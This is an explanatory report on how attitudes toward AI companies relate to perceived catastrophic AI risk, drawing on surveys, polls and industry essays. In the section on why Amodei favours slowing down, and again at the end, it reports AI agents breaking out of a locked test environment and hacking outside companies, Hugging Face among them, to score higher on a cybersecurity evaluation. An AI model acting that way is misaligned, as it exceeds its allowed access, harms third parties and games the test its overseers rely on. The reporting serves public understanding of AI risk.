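# How attitudes toward technology firms shape the perceived risk of advanced AI

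## What is being rated, by whom, and how it is measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes deaths or a loss of human control on a civilisational scale, up to human extinction. Estimates range from practically zero to near certainty, with prominent computer scientists at both ends. People also disagree about whether the companies that build the technology, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are competent and would put safety before profit, and about how far to believe what they say about danger. The two disagreements are hard to separate because a company that builds the most capable systems knows more about them than anyone outside and also has a great deal to gain or lose from what outsiders believe.

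The size of any estimate depends on what the estimator counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and practised forecasters rated several threats to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and it asked about extinction separately. Ezra Karger of the institute said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI specialists put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3%. Either figure could be reported as "the risk from AI", although the first is four times the second.

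Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and it may differ from any measured risk. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field's methods, summarises decades of work which finds that experts tend to look at probability and severity, while members of the public also weigh many other aspects, and that both groups make predictable errors. People overestimate vivid, rare events such as terrorist attacks and underestimate familiar ones such as car accidents. Worldview also affects risk perception. In what researchers call the social amplification of risk, a perceived danger grows or shrinks as information about it passes between people with different outlooks. Opinions about technology companies are plausibly part of such an outlook. Perceptions of catastrophic AI risk are harder to check than perceptions of car accidents, because there is no record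 of past cases to compare them with.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and on internet forums devoted to rational argument, and it spread to journalism in 2023. People often give a p(doom) without a date, a definition of doom, or any indication of whether it assumes that someone builds highly advanced AI. Labels such as "optimist" are just as imprecise. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%.

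The people doing the rating fall into four overlapping groups. Developers are the people, from researchers to chief executives, who work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Critics publicly dispute the companies' conduct or claims; some think the firms understate the danger and others think they inflate it. Policymakers are the legislators, regulators and officials who write and enforce rules. The public is everyone else, and researchers know its views mainly from surveys.

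Some people move between these groups or belong to more than one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became one of the better-known people warning about where the companies are heading. Some developers criticise their employers, or the whole industry, without leaving. Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute.

AI experts are an even wider group of AI researchers and professionals, most of whom do not work at the leading companies. Karger called "expert" an amorphous concept. His team looked for people in academic laboratories, industry and think tanks with experience thinking about AI or one of the other threats, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who qualified. Participants had to be willing to spend four months on forecasts. Karger described the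 result as a convenience sample. An expert average of this kind is weak evidence of what developers as a group believe.

### Three ways of asking about risk

Surveys commonly measure the perceived risk of AI by asking respondents how concerned they are, to give a probability, or to compare AI with other threats. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed this literature, mostly from the United States and Britain, and found that researchers still lacked established measures they could reuse across studies.

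Questions about concern are the hardest to interpret, although they are the easiest to answer. In a 2023 poll that Dreksler and colleagues cite, half of about a thousand registered US voters were very or extremely concerned about AI causing human extinction. Voters could give that answer because they expect extinction, or because they dread the idea even though they think it very unlikely. The wording of such questions usually doesn't distinguish between these reasons, or between worry for oneself and worry for society.

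People who seldom deal with small probabilities give unstable estimates of them, even though a probability looks exact. Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The typical answer was 2%, between those of the specialists and the practised forecasters. The team then asked the same people again, giving them eight or ten known odds for comparison, such as the lifetime chance of dying by lightning, roughly one in 300,000. This time the median answer was one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

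The second answer isn't necessarily closer to what respondents believe than the first, because both response formats can affect the result. A list of tiny odds can pull answers down, while a percentage scale can keep them high because few people think of writing 0.0001%. When the researchers repeated the exercise without the smallest of the reference odds, several respondents chose the lowest figure still listed. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say "very low".

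Ready-made answer options have a similar effect. For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and asked how likely various global threats were, each defined as something that would significantly harm at least a tenth of humanity. Taken literally, the average answers imply that about eight of the 15 threats would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe warn against this literal reading, and one explanation they offer for the answers is that respondents clustered around the middle option, 40–60%.

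Risk estimates also depend on the conditions stated in the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI existential risk. Before the talk, the median listener put the existential risk from advanced AI at 50%. That is 25 times the 2% from Karger's online sample, but the Harvard question concerned AI "developed unimpeded", and the respondents had chosen to attend. Someone who expects governments or companies to intervene could consistently give both estimates.

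AI can seem less of a concern when it is compared with other threats than when it is rated alone. In the 2018 survey, each respondent rated five of 15 threats, and harm from AI came out as the least likely and among the least severe. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe asked the same sample about the long-run effect of machines that outperform the typical human at almost every economically relevant task, 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. The difference may be partly due to time frames, since the threat ratings covered only the next ten years. A 2023 poll described by Dreksler and colleagues used a single time frame of 50 years. In that poll, 28% of Americans saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation, but every other threat on the list drew a higher share.

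Respondents who see a list may also pick a threat they had never thought about before, so some researchers ask people to name threats without giving them options. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites an earlier open-ended survey in which about 7% of US respondents mentioned AI. Unprompted answers show which threats are on people's minds, but not how likely people think those threats are.

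Similar figures from different question formats can measure different things. Zhang and Dafoe report the 12% of Americans who chose the "extremely bad" outcome alongside a result from an earlier survey of AI researchers, who gave that outcome an average probability of 9%. The 12% is a share of people, while the 9% is an average of probabilities. Suppose a hundred people each believe that extinction has a 10% chance and that some milder outcome is more likely. If they must choose the one outcome they expect, nobody will choose extinction, but if they give probabilities, the average for extinction will be 10%.

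When people rate how important a risk is, their answers can also reflect how likely they think it is. Respondents in 2018 considered it less important to manage failures of critical AI systems, described in the questionnaire as killing at least 10% of all humans, than to manage AI that acts against its users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe took this to mean that respondents gave the larger disaster a lower rating because they thought it was unlikely.

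Surveys can still help show how attitudes to firms affect risk ratings. If everyone in a survey answers the same question, an unfamiliar scale may shift all the answers up or down but still leave more worried respondents with higher ratings than less worried ones. Comparing people within one survey is therefore safer than comparing levels between surveys, particularly where the groups answered in different formats.

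### Confidence in technology firms before the AI boom

"Distrust of tech" can refer to at least three attitudes: distrust of a particular firm, of the technology industry, or of new technology in general, whoever makes it. The same person may admire one AI company and despise another, or welcome the technology but resent the people who own it. Trust in firms here means believing that the companies building AI are competent and will put safety before profit. Techno-skepticism is a general unease about new technology and the motives of those who develop it.

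In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, about 44% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI in the public interest, slightly below the figures for university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). For managing the use of AI, the figure was 41%, well above the federal government's 26%. But respondents had less confidence in each of the large technology companies they were asked about by name. Facebook ranked last of all the organisations on the list, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it at all. Confidence in "tech companies" as a category is therefore a poor guide to how people regard a particular company. OpenAI was so little known in 2018 that the questionnaire had to include a description of it.

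These ratings were already mixed, and they came before a steep fall in confidence. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* traces that fall with the American Institutional Confidence poll, which measured confidence in a range of institutions on a scale from 1 to 4. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 5,400 people in June and July 2018 and 4,070 between July and October 2021. Because 2,370 people took part both times, the researchers could follow changes in the same individuals.

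Average confidence fell for every institution that appeared in both waves. It fell most for the three technology companies among them, Facebook, Amazon and Google, which each lost between 13% and 18% of their average score, so a score of 3 would drop to about 2.5. In 2018 Amazon was the second most trusted institution in the poll and Google the fourth. By 2021 both were near the middle, and Facebook had fallen from third-least trusted to least trusted among the institutions in both waves. Twitter, which the researchers added in 2021, scored even lower.

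The researchers had expected confidence to rise, because they thought the controversy over the 2016 US election had already depressed trust by 2018 and that Amazon and Google would gain from their usefulness in the pandemic. Instead, confidence fell in every group they examined by age, race, gender, education and party. The youngest fifth of the panel lost confidence fastest, and the drop among Republicans was more than 50% larger than among Democrats. Brookings suggests that worries about how the companies handle private data explain part of the fall, but the poll did not test this.

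The study did provide some evidence on techno-skepticism. In 2018, respondents said whether they expected technology to make American society, and their own lives, better or worse over the next ten years. The researchers used those answers, along with demographic details and each person's 2018 confidence in the three companies, to predict confidence in 2021. Of two otherwise similar people with equal confidence in 2018, the one who expected technology to make life worse tended to have less confidence in 2021. General unease about technology is thus linked to distrust of firms but is not the same thing, which makes it a possible confounder. It could lower a person's trust in AI companies and separately raise the danger they see in AI, so that the two move together without either causing the other.

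All of this predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, went on to compete in building advanced AI, with reputations already formed by search, shopping and social media. OpenAI and Anthropic started with hardly any public reputation.

### Two routes from distrust to perceived risk

Distrust of a firm could raise perceived risk by leading people to expect carelessness. A person who believes a company puts profit before safety will expect it to cut testing short, release systems too early and keep quiet about faults. If advanced AI could do catastrophic harm at all, a careless company would be more likely to cause it.

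Distrust could also lower perceived risk, because many of the most prominent warnings come from the firms themselves. People may discount these warnings, giving them less weight because the firms seem to gain from being believed. Talk of world-changing power may work as advertising, and alarm may bring rules that a large company can afford and a small rival cannot. The second suspicion is a fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to suit their own interests. A listener with these suspicions might still accept a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by imitating it.

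Distrust of a company may raise perceived risk if people think the company reckless, and lower it if they think its warnings overblown. Both effects may occur in one population, or even in one person. A survey that finds no overall relation between trust and perceived risk could therefore mean either that distrust has no influence or that the two effects cancel out.

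## How far the groups' ratings differ

AI experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but also think a serious AI accident is more likely. Which group is more worried therefore depends on the question. Some of the figures come from polls of the public alone, whose wording varies between pollsters. Others come from a few surveys in which several groups were asked the same question.

Three polls of the American public date from September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI industry were in the news. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the Polish news site Interia gives the full range of answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared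 on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Two earlier polls used different wording. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters, and Rethink Priorities (2023) questioned 2,444 adults.

The Pew Research Center compared more than 5,000 American adults with about 1,000 AI experts. Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, discussed the results in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly predictions from computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy experts. The panel also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in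 forecasting competitions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers on catastrophe. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that included a group outside the United States, members of the Greek association for AI.

| Group | Survey and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
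| US adults | Same poll | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| US adults | Same poll | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Human misuse 52%, autonomous agents 33%, neither 2%, no opinion 12% |
| US adults | Politico, as given by Interia, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
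| US adults | CBS News, September 2026 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do; even more worry about human misuse |
| US registered voters | Jain, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely 27% |
| US adults | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | AI 4% |
| US adults | Same poll | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and in the next 50? | At least moderately likely: 9% and 22% |
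| AI experts and US adults | Pew, as discussed with Wiblin, 2025 | How concerned are you about AI leading to job loss? | Highly concerned: experts 25%, public 56% |
| AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | What is the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
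| AI experts | Same survey | What is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100? | Medians: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Greek AI association | *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, early 2010s | If machines reach human level, how good or bad will the long-run effect on humanity be? | Existential catastrophe: 6% on average |
| Staff of the leading AI firms | None of these surveys | | No comparable figure |
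| Policymakers | None of these surveys | | No comparable figure |

### Concern and distrust in September 2026

Each poll's headline figure depends on which answers are counted together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines respondents who are very concerned (38%) with those who are somewhat concerned. The figure usually cited from the Politico poll, 63%, counts everyone who sees at least a moderate risk. Counting only those who see a significant risk or near certainty gives 37%, while counting everyone who sees any risk, however small, gives 78%. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", though people who see a very small risk also think that it could.

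Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interpreted the same answers as terror, although respondents had rated the size of the risk, not their fear.

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked different questions about the fear that AI will act on its own, so their results aren't directly comparable. CBS let people say they worried about both this and human misuse, and most did. Quinnipiac made respondents choose one, and only 33% chose autonomous agents. Misuse ranked first in both polls, but many of those who chose it in Quinnipiac's may also fear autonomous AI, so the 33% doesn't measure how many Americans do. The choice has some bearing on attitudes to firms, because a developer is the obvious culprit if its system escapes control, while part of the blame for misuse falls on the user.

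In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. The similar percentages don't mean that the same people gave both answers. The overlap could be anywhere from 47% to 73% of the sample, and would be about 54% if the two attitudes were unrelated.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, combined attitudes toward AI companies and the perceived risk of AI in one item. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Respondents who didn't share this worry may have trusted the companies, or may have expected no serious harm whatever the companies did, and the item can't distinguish between these reasons.

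Landymore reports that only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. If the Politico and Quinnipiac samples are comparable, at least 48% of Americans distrust AI leaders but don't consider their warnings a marketing stunt.

### How far wording moves the answer

In April 2023, about 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. The other named threats were climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. The gap between this 4% and Politico's 63% does not by itself show a surge in alarm. Nearly three and a half years of AI development and news coverage separate the two polls, but their questions also differ, and the 2023 poll counted only people who ranked AI above every other threat. A person who thinks AI poses a moderate risk to humanity, and nuclear war a slightly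 larger one, would count toward Politico's 63% but not the 4%.

Polls from a single spring better show how much wording can affect answers. Rethink Priorities asked its respondents about AI alone as well as about the list of threats, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, rising to 22% within 50 years. A slightly earlier YouGov poll, which Rethink Priorities cites for comparison, set no time limit, and 17% called AI-caused extinction very likely and 27% somewhat likely, 44% in total. The estimates for 2023 range from 4% to 44%. Differences between the two pollsters' samples may explain part of that range, but the 4%, 9% and 22% all came from the same people.

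Worry also depends on how the question is worded. In the YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. Similarly, Jain found in 2026 that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Nearly all of those who thought extinction likely, 25% of all voters, did not name AI.

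Jain's title attributes this to voters who "don't care". But they may care and doubt that politicians can help, or they may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. In that last case, the survey answer may not reflect a settled belief for distrust of a company to strengthen or weaken.

Party differences look modest beside these effects. In the Politico poll, about 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. In each group, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. Most of the gap comes from the next answer down, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a wider gap, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned.

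### One question, several groups

Pew found that the public was much more pessimistic than AI experts, but about harms well short of catastrophe. The public was more concerned about job loss, and only 24% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 76% of the experts. Another 43% of the public thought it would harm them. About half of the experts (51%) would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. The experts' views also differed widely, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women foreseeing a positive future with AI.

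Neither the public nor the experts had much confidence that industry or government would regulate AI effectively. Because both groups share this distrust, it can't by itself explain why they expect such different things from AI.

The groups fell in the same order in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Asked in April and May 2026 about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts predicted a positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public. But experts were no more hopeful than the public about relationships, with about two-thirds of each group expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones.

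Members of the public are less likely to expect good from AI, but they give lower odds of a serious accident than experts and superforecasters do. When the institute asked a few weeks later about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the public's median estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

One possible reason is that the public expects a less powerful technology. The institute asked when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Someone who expects weaker AI can expect both fewer disasters and fewer benefits without contradiction. Experts may also know more ways for things to go wrong. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors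 that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a machine with hostile aims.

Superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups about the smaller event but the least pessimistic about a much larger disaster. In the institute's earlier tournament, they put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, compared with the specialists' 12%. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey argued that early accidents would lead governments to impose protective rules before any disaster could reach that size. Someone who believes this can expect serious accidents and still consider a global catastrophe very unlikely.

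For a catastrophe on that larger scale, the institute's 2026 summary gives medians only for the experts, and these depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Two experts with the same opinion of every AI company could therefore differ fivefold in their estimates because one expects faster progress.

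Experts give far higher probabilities of catastrophe when the threshold for it is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 international experts revised their ratings over several rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The median LEAP expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress. Much of this difference comes from the definitions. The Delphi panel counted more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, whereas LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths.

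Even so, the Delphi ratings are high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks on the list overlap, so the experts may not believe the overall chance is that high.

Medians also don't show how far informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. This ratio of about 170 to one isn't typical, because the institute had picked people who disagreed, but it is much larger than the gaps between group medians.

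### Developers, policymakers and other countries

The best-known figures from developers are statements by individuals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei, who puts the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10–25%. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence but gave no number. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

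Amodei's estimate has no date and a loosely described outcome, so it can't be compared with a LEAP median. Hubinger's is specific enough for a rough comparison. His probability of extinction within ten years is at least as high as the median LEAP expert's probability of a lesser catastrophe by the end of the century if progress is rapid. But both men chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues may be more or less worried. Others in the field share their concern. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, which the same paper cites, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

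Company leaders and LEAP's panel also disagree about how fast AI will advance. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Those forecasts were mostly about progress rather than catastrophe. But the experts' own estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary fivefold with the pace of progress, so disagreement about pace could explain part of the gap between them and the more worried developers.

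Policymakers' ratings are harder to compare with those of other groups. LEAP includes policy experts, but they may not hold office, and the institute's headline medians combine their answers with those of the other specialists. A single official's percentage, such as Lina Khan's 15%, is only one person's view, as is Amodei's.

The Greek result comes from a survey that asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, members of the Greek association put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 6%. The most-cited AI authors put it at 8%, while participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on human-level AI put it at 18% and 24%, respectively. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* notes that the two technical groups were notably less worried than the two theoretical ones, so the Greek members' answer may reflect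 the kind of work they did more than their country. They answered before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so their answer can't reflect an opinion of either firm. They were also specialists, which makes them a poor guide to the Greek public. The general-public polls from 2023 and September 2026 are all American.

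## Two views inside the industry of how dangerous AI is

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both expect AI to do a great deal of good, and both lead companies that profit as it spreads. Amodei also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and wants development to slow, while Huang thinks talk of catastrophe is itself doing damage. Neither man is a techno-skeptic, so general unease about technology can't explain why they disagree. It is unknown how many developers side with each of them.

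### The case for building while warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) starts from how powerful he expects AI to be. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He thinks the same power makes AI dangerous, and he lists the risks of loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

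He then argues that someone will build AI. If a company that worries about the dangers stays out, he says, humanity either goes without the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian states.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the chance of disaster from AI depends on who builds it and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A developer's safeguards determine whether someone can use its model to make a biological weapon. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well staff can inspect its workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right choices can make these risks very small.

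By this argument, a careful company's own models will be safer, but to lower the risk from the whole industry, the company must also change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Rivals can also copy published safety techniques.

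Setting a good example may not restrain a rival who is willing to cut corners, so the last step is to warn the public and ask for rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Anthropic proposed legislation alongside the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

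This argument requires only a chance of catastrophe large enough to be worth reducing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei grants that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines and that some or all of the risks may never materialise.

### Why slow down now

Amodei didn't always favour slowing down. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

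Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

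Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident supports only part of that forecast, because it showed agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, but Amodei extrapolates the greater capability from the pace of progress.

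By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
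3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Anthropic co-founder doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. He also backs restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In July, 1,171 employees of several competing companies had made a related request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competitive pressure is intense, so no company or country wants to slow down alone.

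The race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by speeding ahead, whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. An employee can therefore consistently believe that the race is dangerous and still take part in it. But the premise that someone will build the technology is true partly because each company acts on it. Swante Scholz of Google, one of the signatories, worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

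The letter gives no probability, so it is weak evidence of how large its signatories think the risk is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely.

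The letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that concern extends well beyond Anthropic. In a copy made on 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. More than half worked for companies other than Anthropic, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

### Why Anthropic should be the one to build it

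The first view is weakest where it moves from "a cautious builder is better than a careless one" to "we are the cautious builder", because a reckless company could make the same claim. Amodei cites Anthropic's record as evidence. He says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though he admits to many mistakes. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe ones.

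Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible public share offering. Regardless of what the filing implies about the sincerity of Anthropic's warnings, new shareholders could add to the commercial pressure that Amodei himself blames for a race to the bottom.

Embedded evaluators are his best answer, because they would let outsiders check some of what they must now take on trust. The evaluators could catch a company that breaks its safety commitments, but they would find it much harder to judge whether those commitments are enough to control a system far more capable than any that exists.

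Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported a colleague who had resigned in protest, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that the right choices can make the risks very small. The two positions are compatible only if Anthropic finds a method in time or stops before it needs one. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion itself, possibly when stopping would be most expensive.

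If the danger depends on people's choices, an estimate like Hubinger's is partly a forecast of how companies and governments will behave. Even the lower end of Amodei's 10–25% range is far from "very small", and by his account the difference must come largely from the chance that people choose badly. Someone who trusts the industry more could accept everything he says about the technology and still give a lower figure.

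Anthropic could also be careful and still make matters worse. Amodei says that a leading company pushes its rivals harder towards better practice, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

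Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist. Anthropic's example might reduce that to 15%, but by speeding up the race it might also add six percentage points, for a total of 21%. Anthropic could then be the most careful company in the industry and still have made the world more dangerous. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so neither Amodei nor his critics can measure the two effects directly.

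### The case that fear is exaggerated and harmful

Huang set out the second view in January 2026 on the podcast *No Priors*. Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry* quotes him as seeing no "reasonable ability to create god AI", meaning a system with a supreme understanding of everything from human language to proteins and physics. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) reports his argument that fear makes AI less safe, because when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, it scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. On this view, AI becomes safer through further development, so slowing development also delays safety improvements.

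Huang's technical premise is weaker than it looks, because a system can be dangerous without being godlike. The attack Amodei describes would require great skill at hacking and coordination but no understanding of proteins.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs, makes a more detailed technical argument. He has long argued that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world. He thinks making them bigger won't fix this, so they won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and he expects engineers to build limits into the goals of more capable machines. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely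 than a nuclear Holocaust".

If LeCun is right about language models, the leading companies' current methods will stall before they produce superintelligence. That would lower the risk over the next decade or so, but it would be weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because LeCun wants to build a more capable kind of system himself. The July incident also suggests that a model can plan and carry out a harmful attack without human-level understanding, and while lacking much of what LeCun considers essential to intelligence. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, worked their way to a machine with internet access and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

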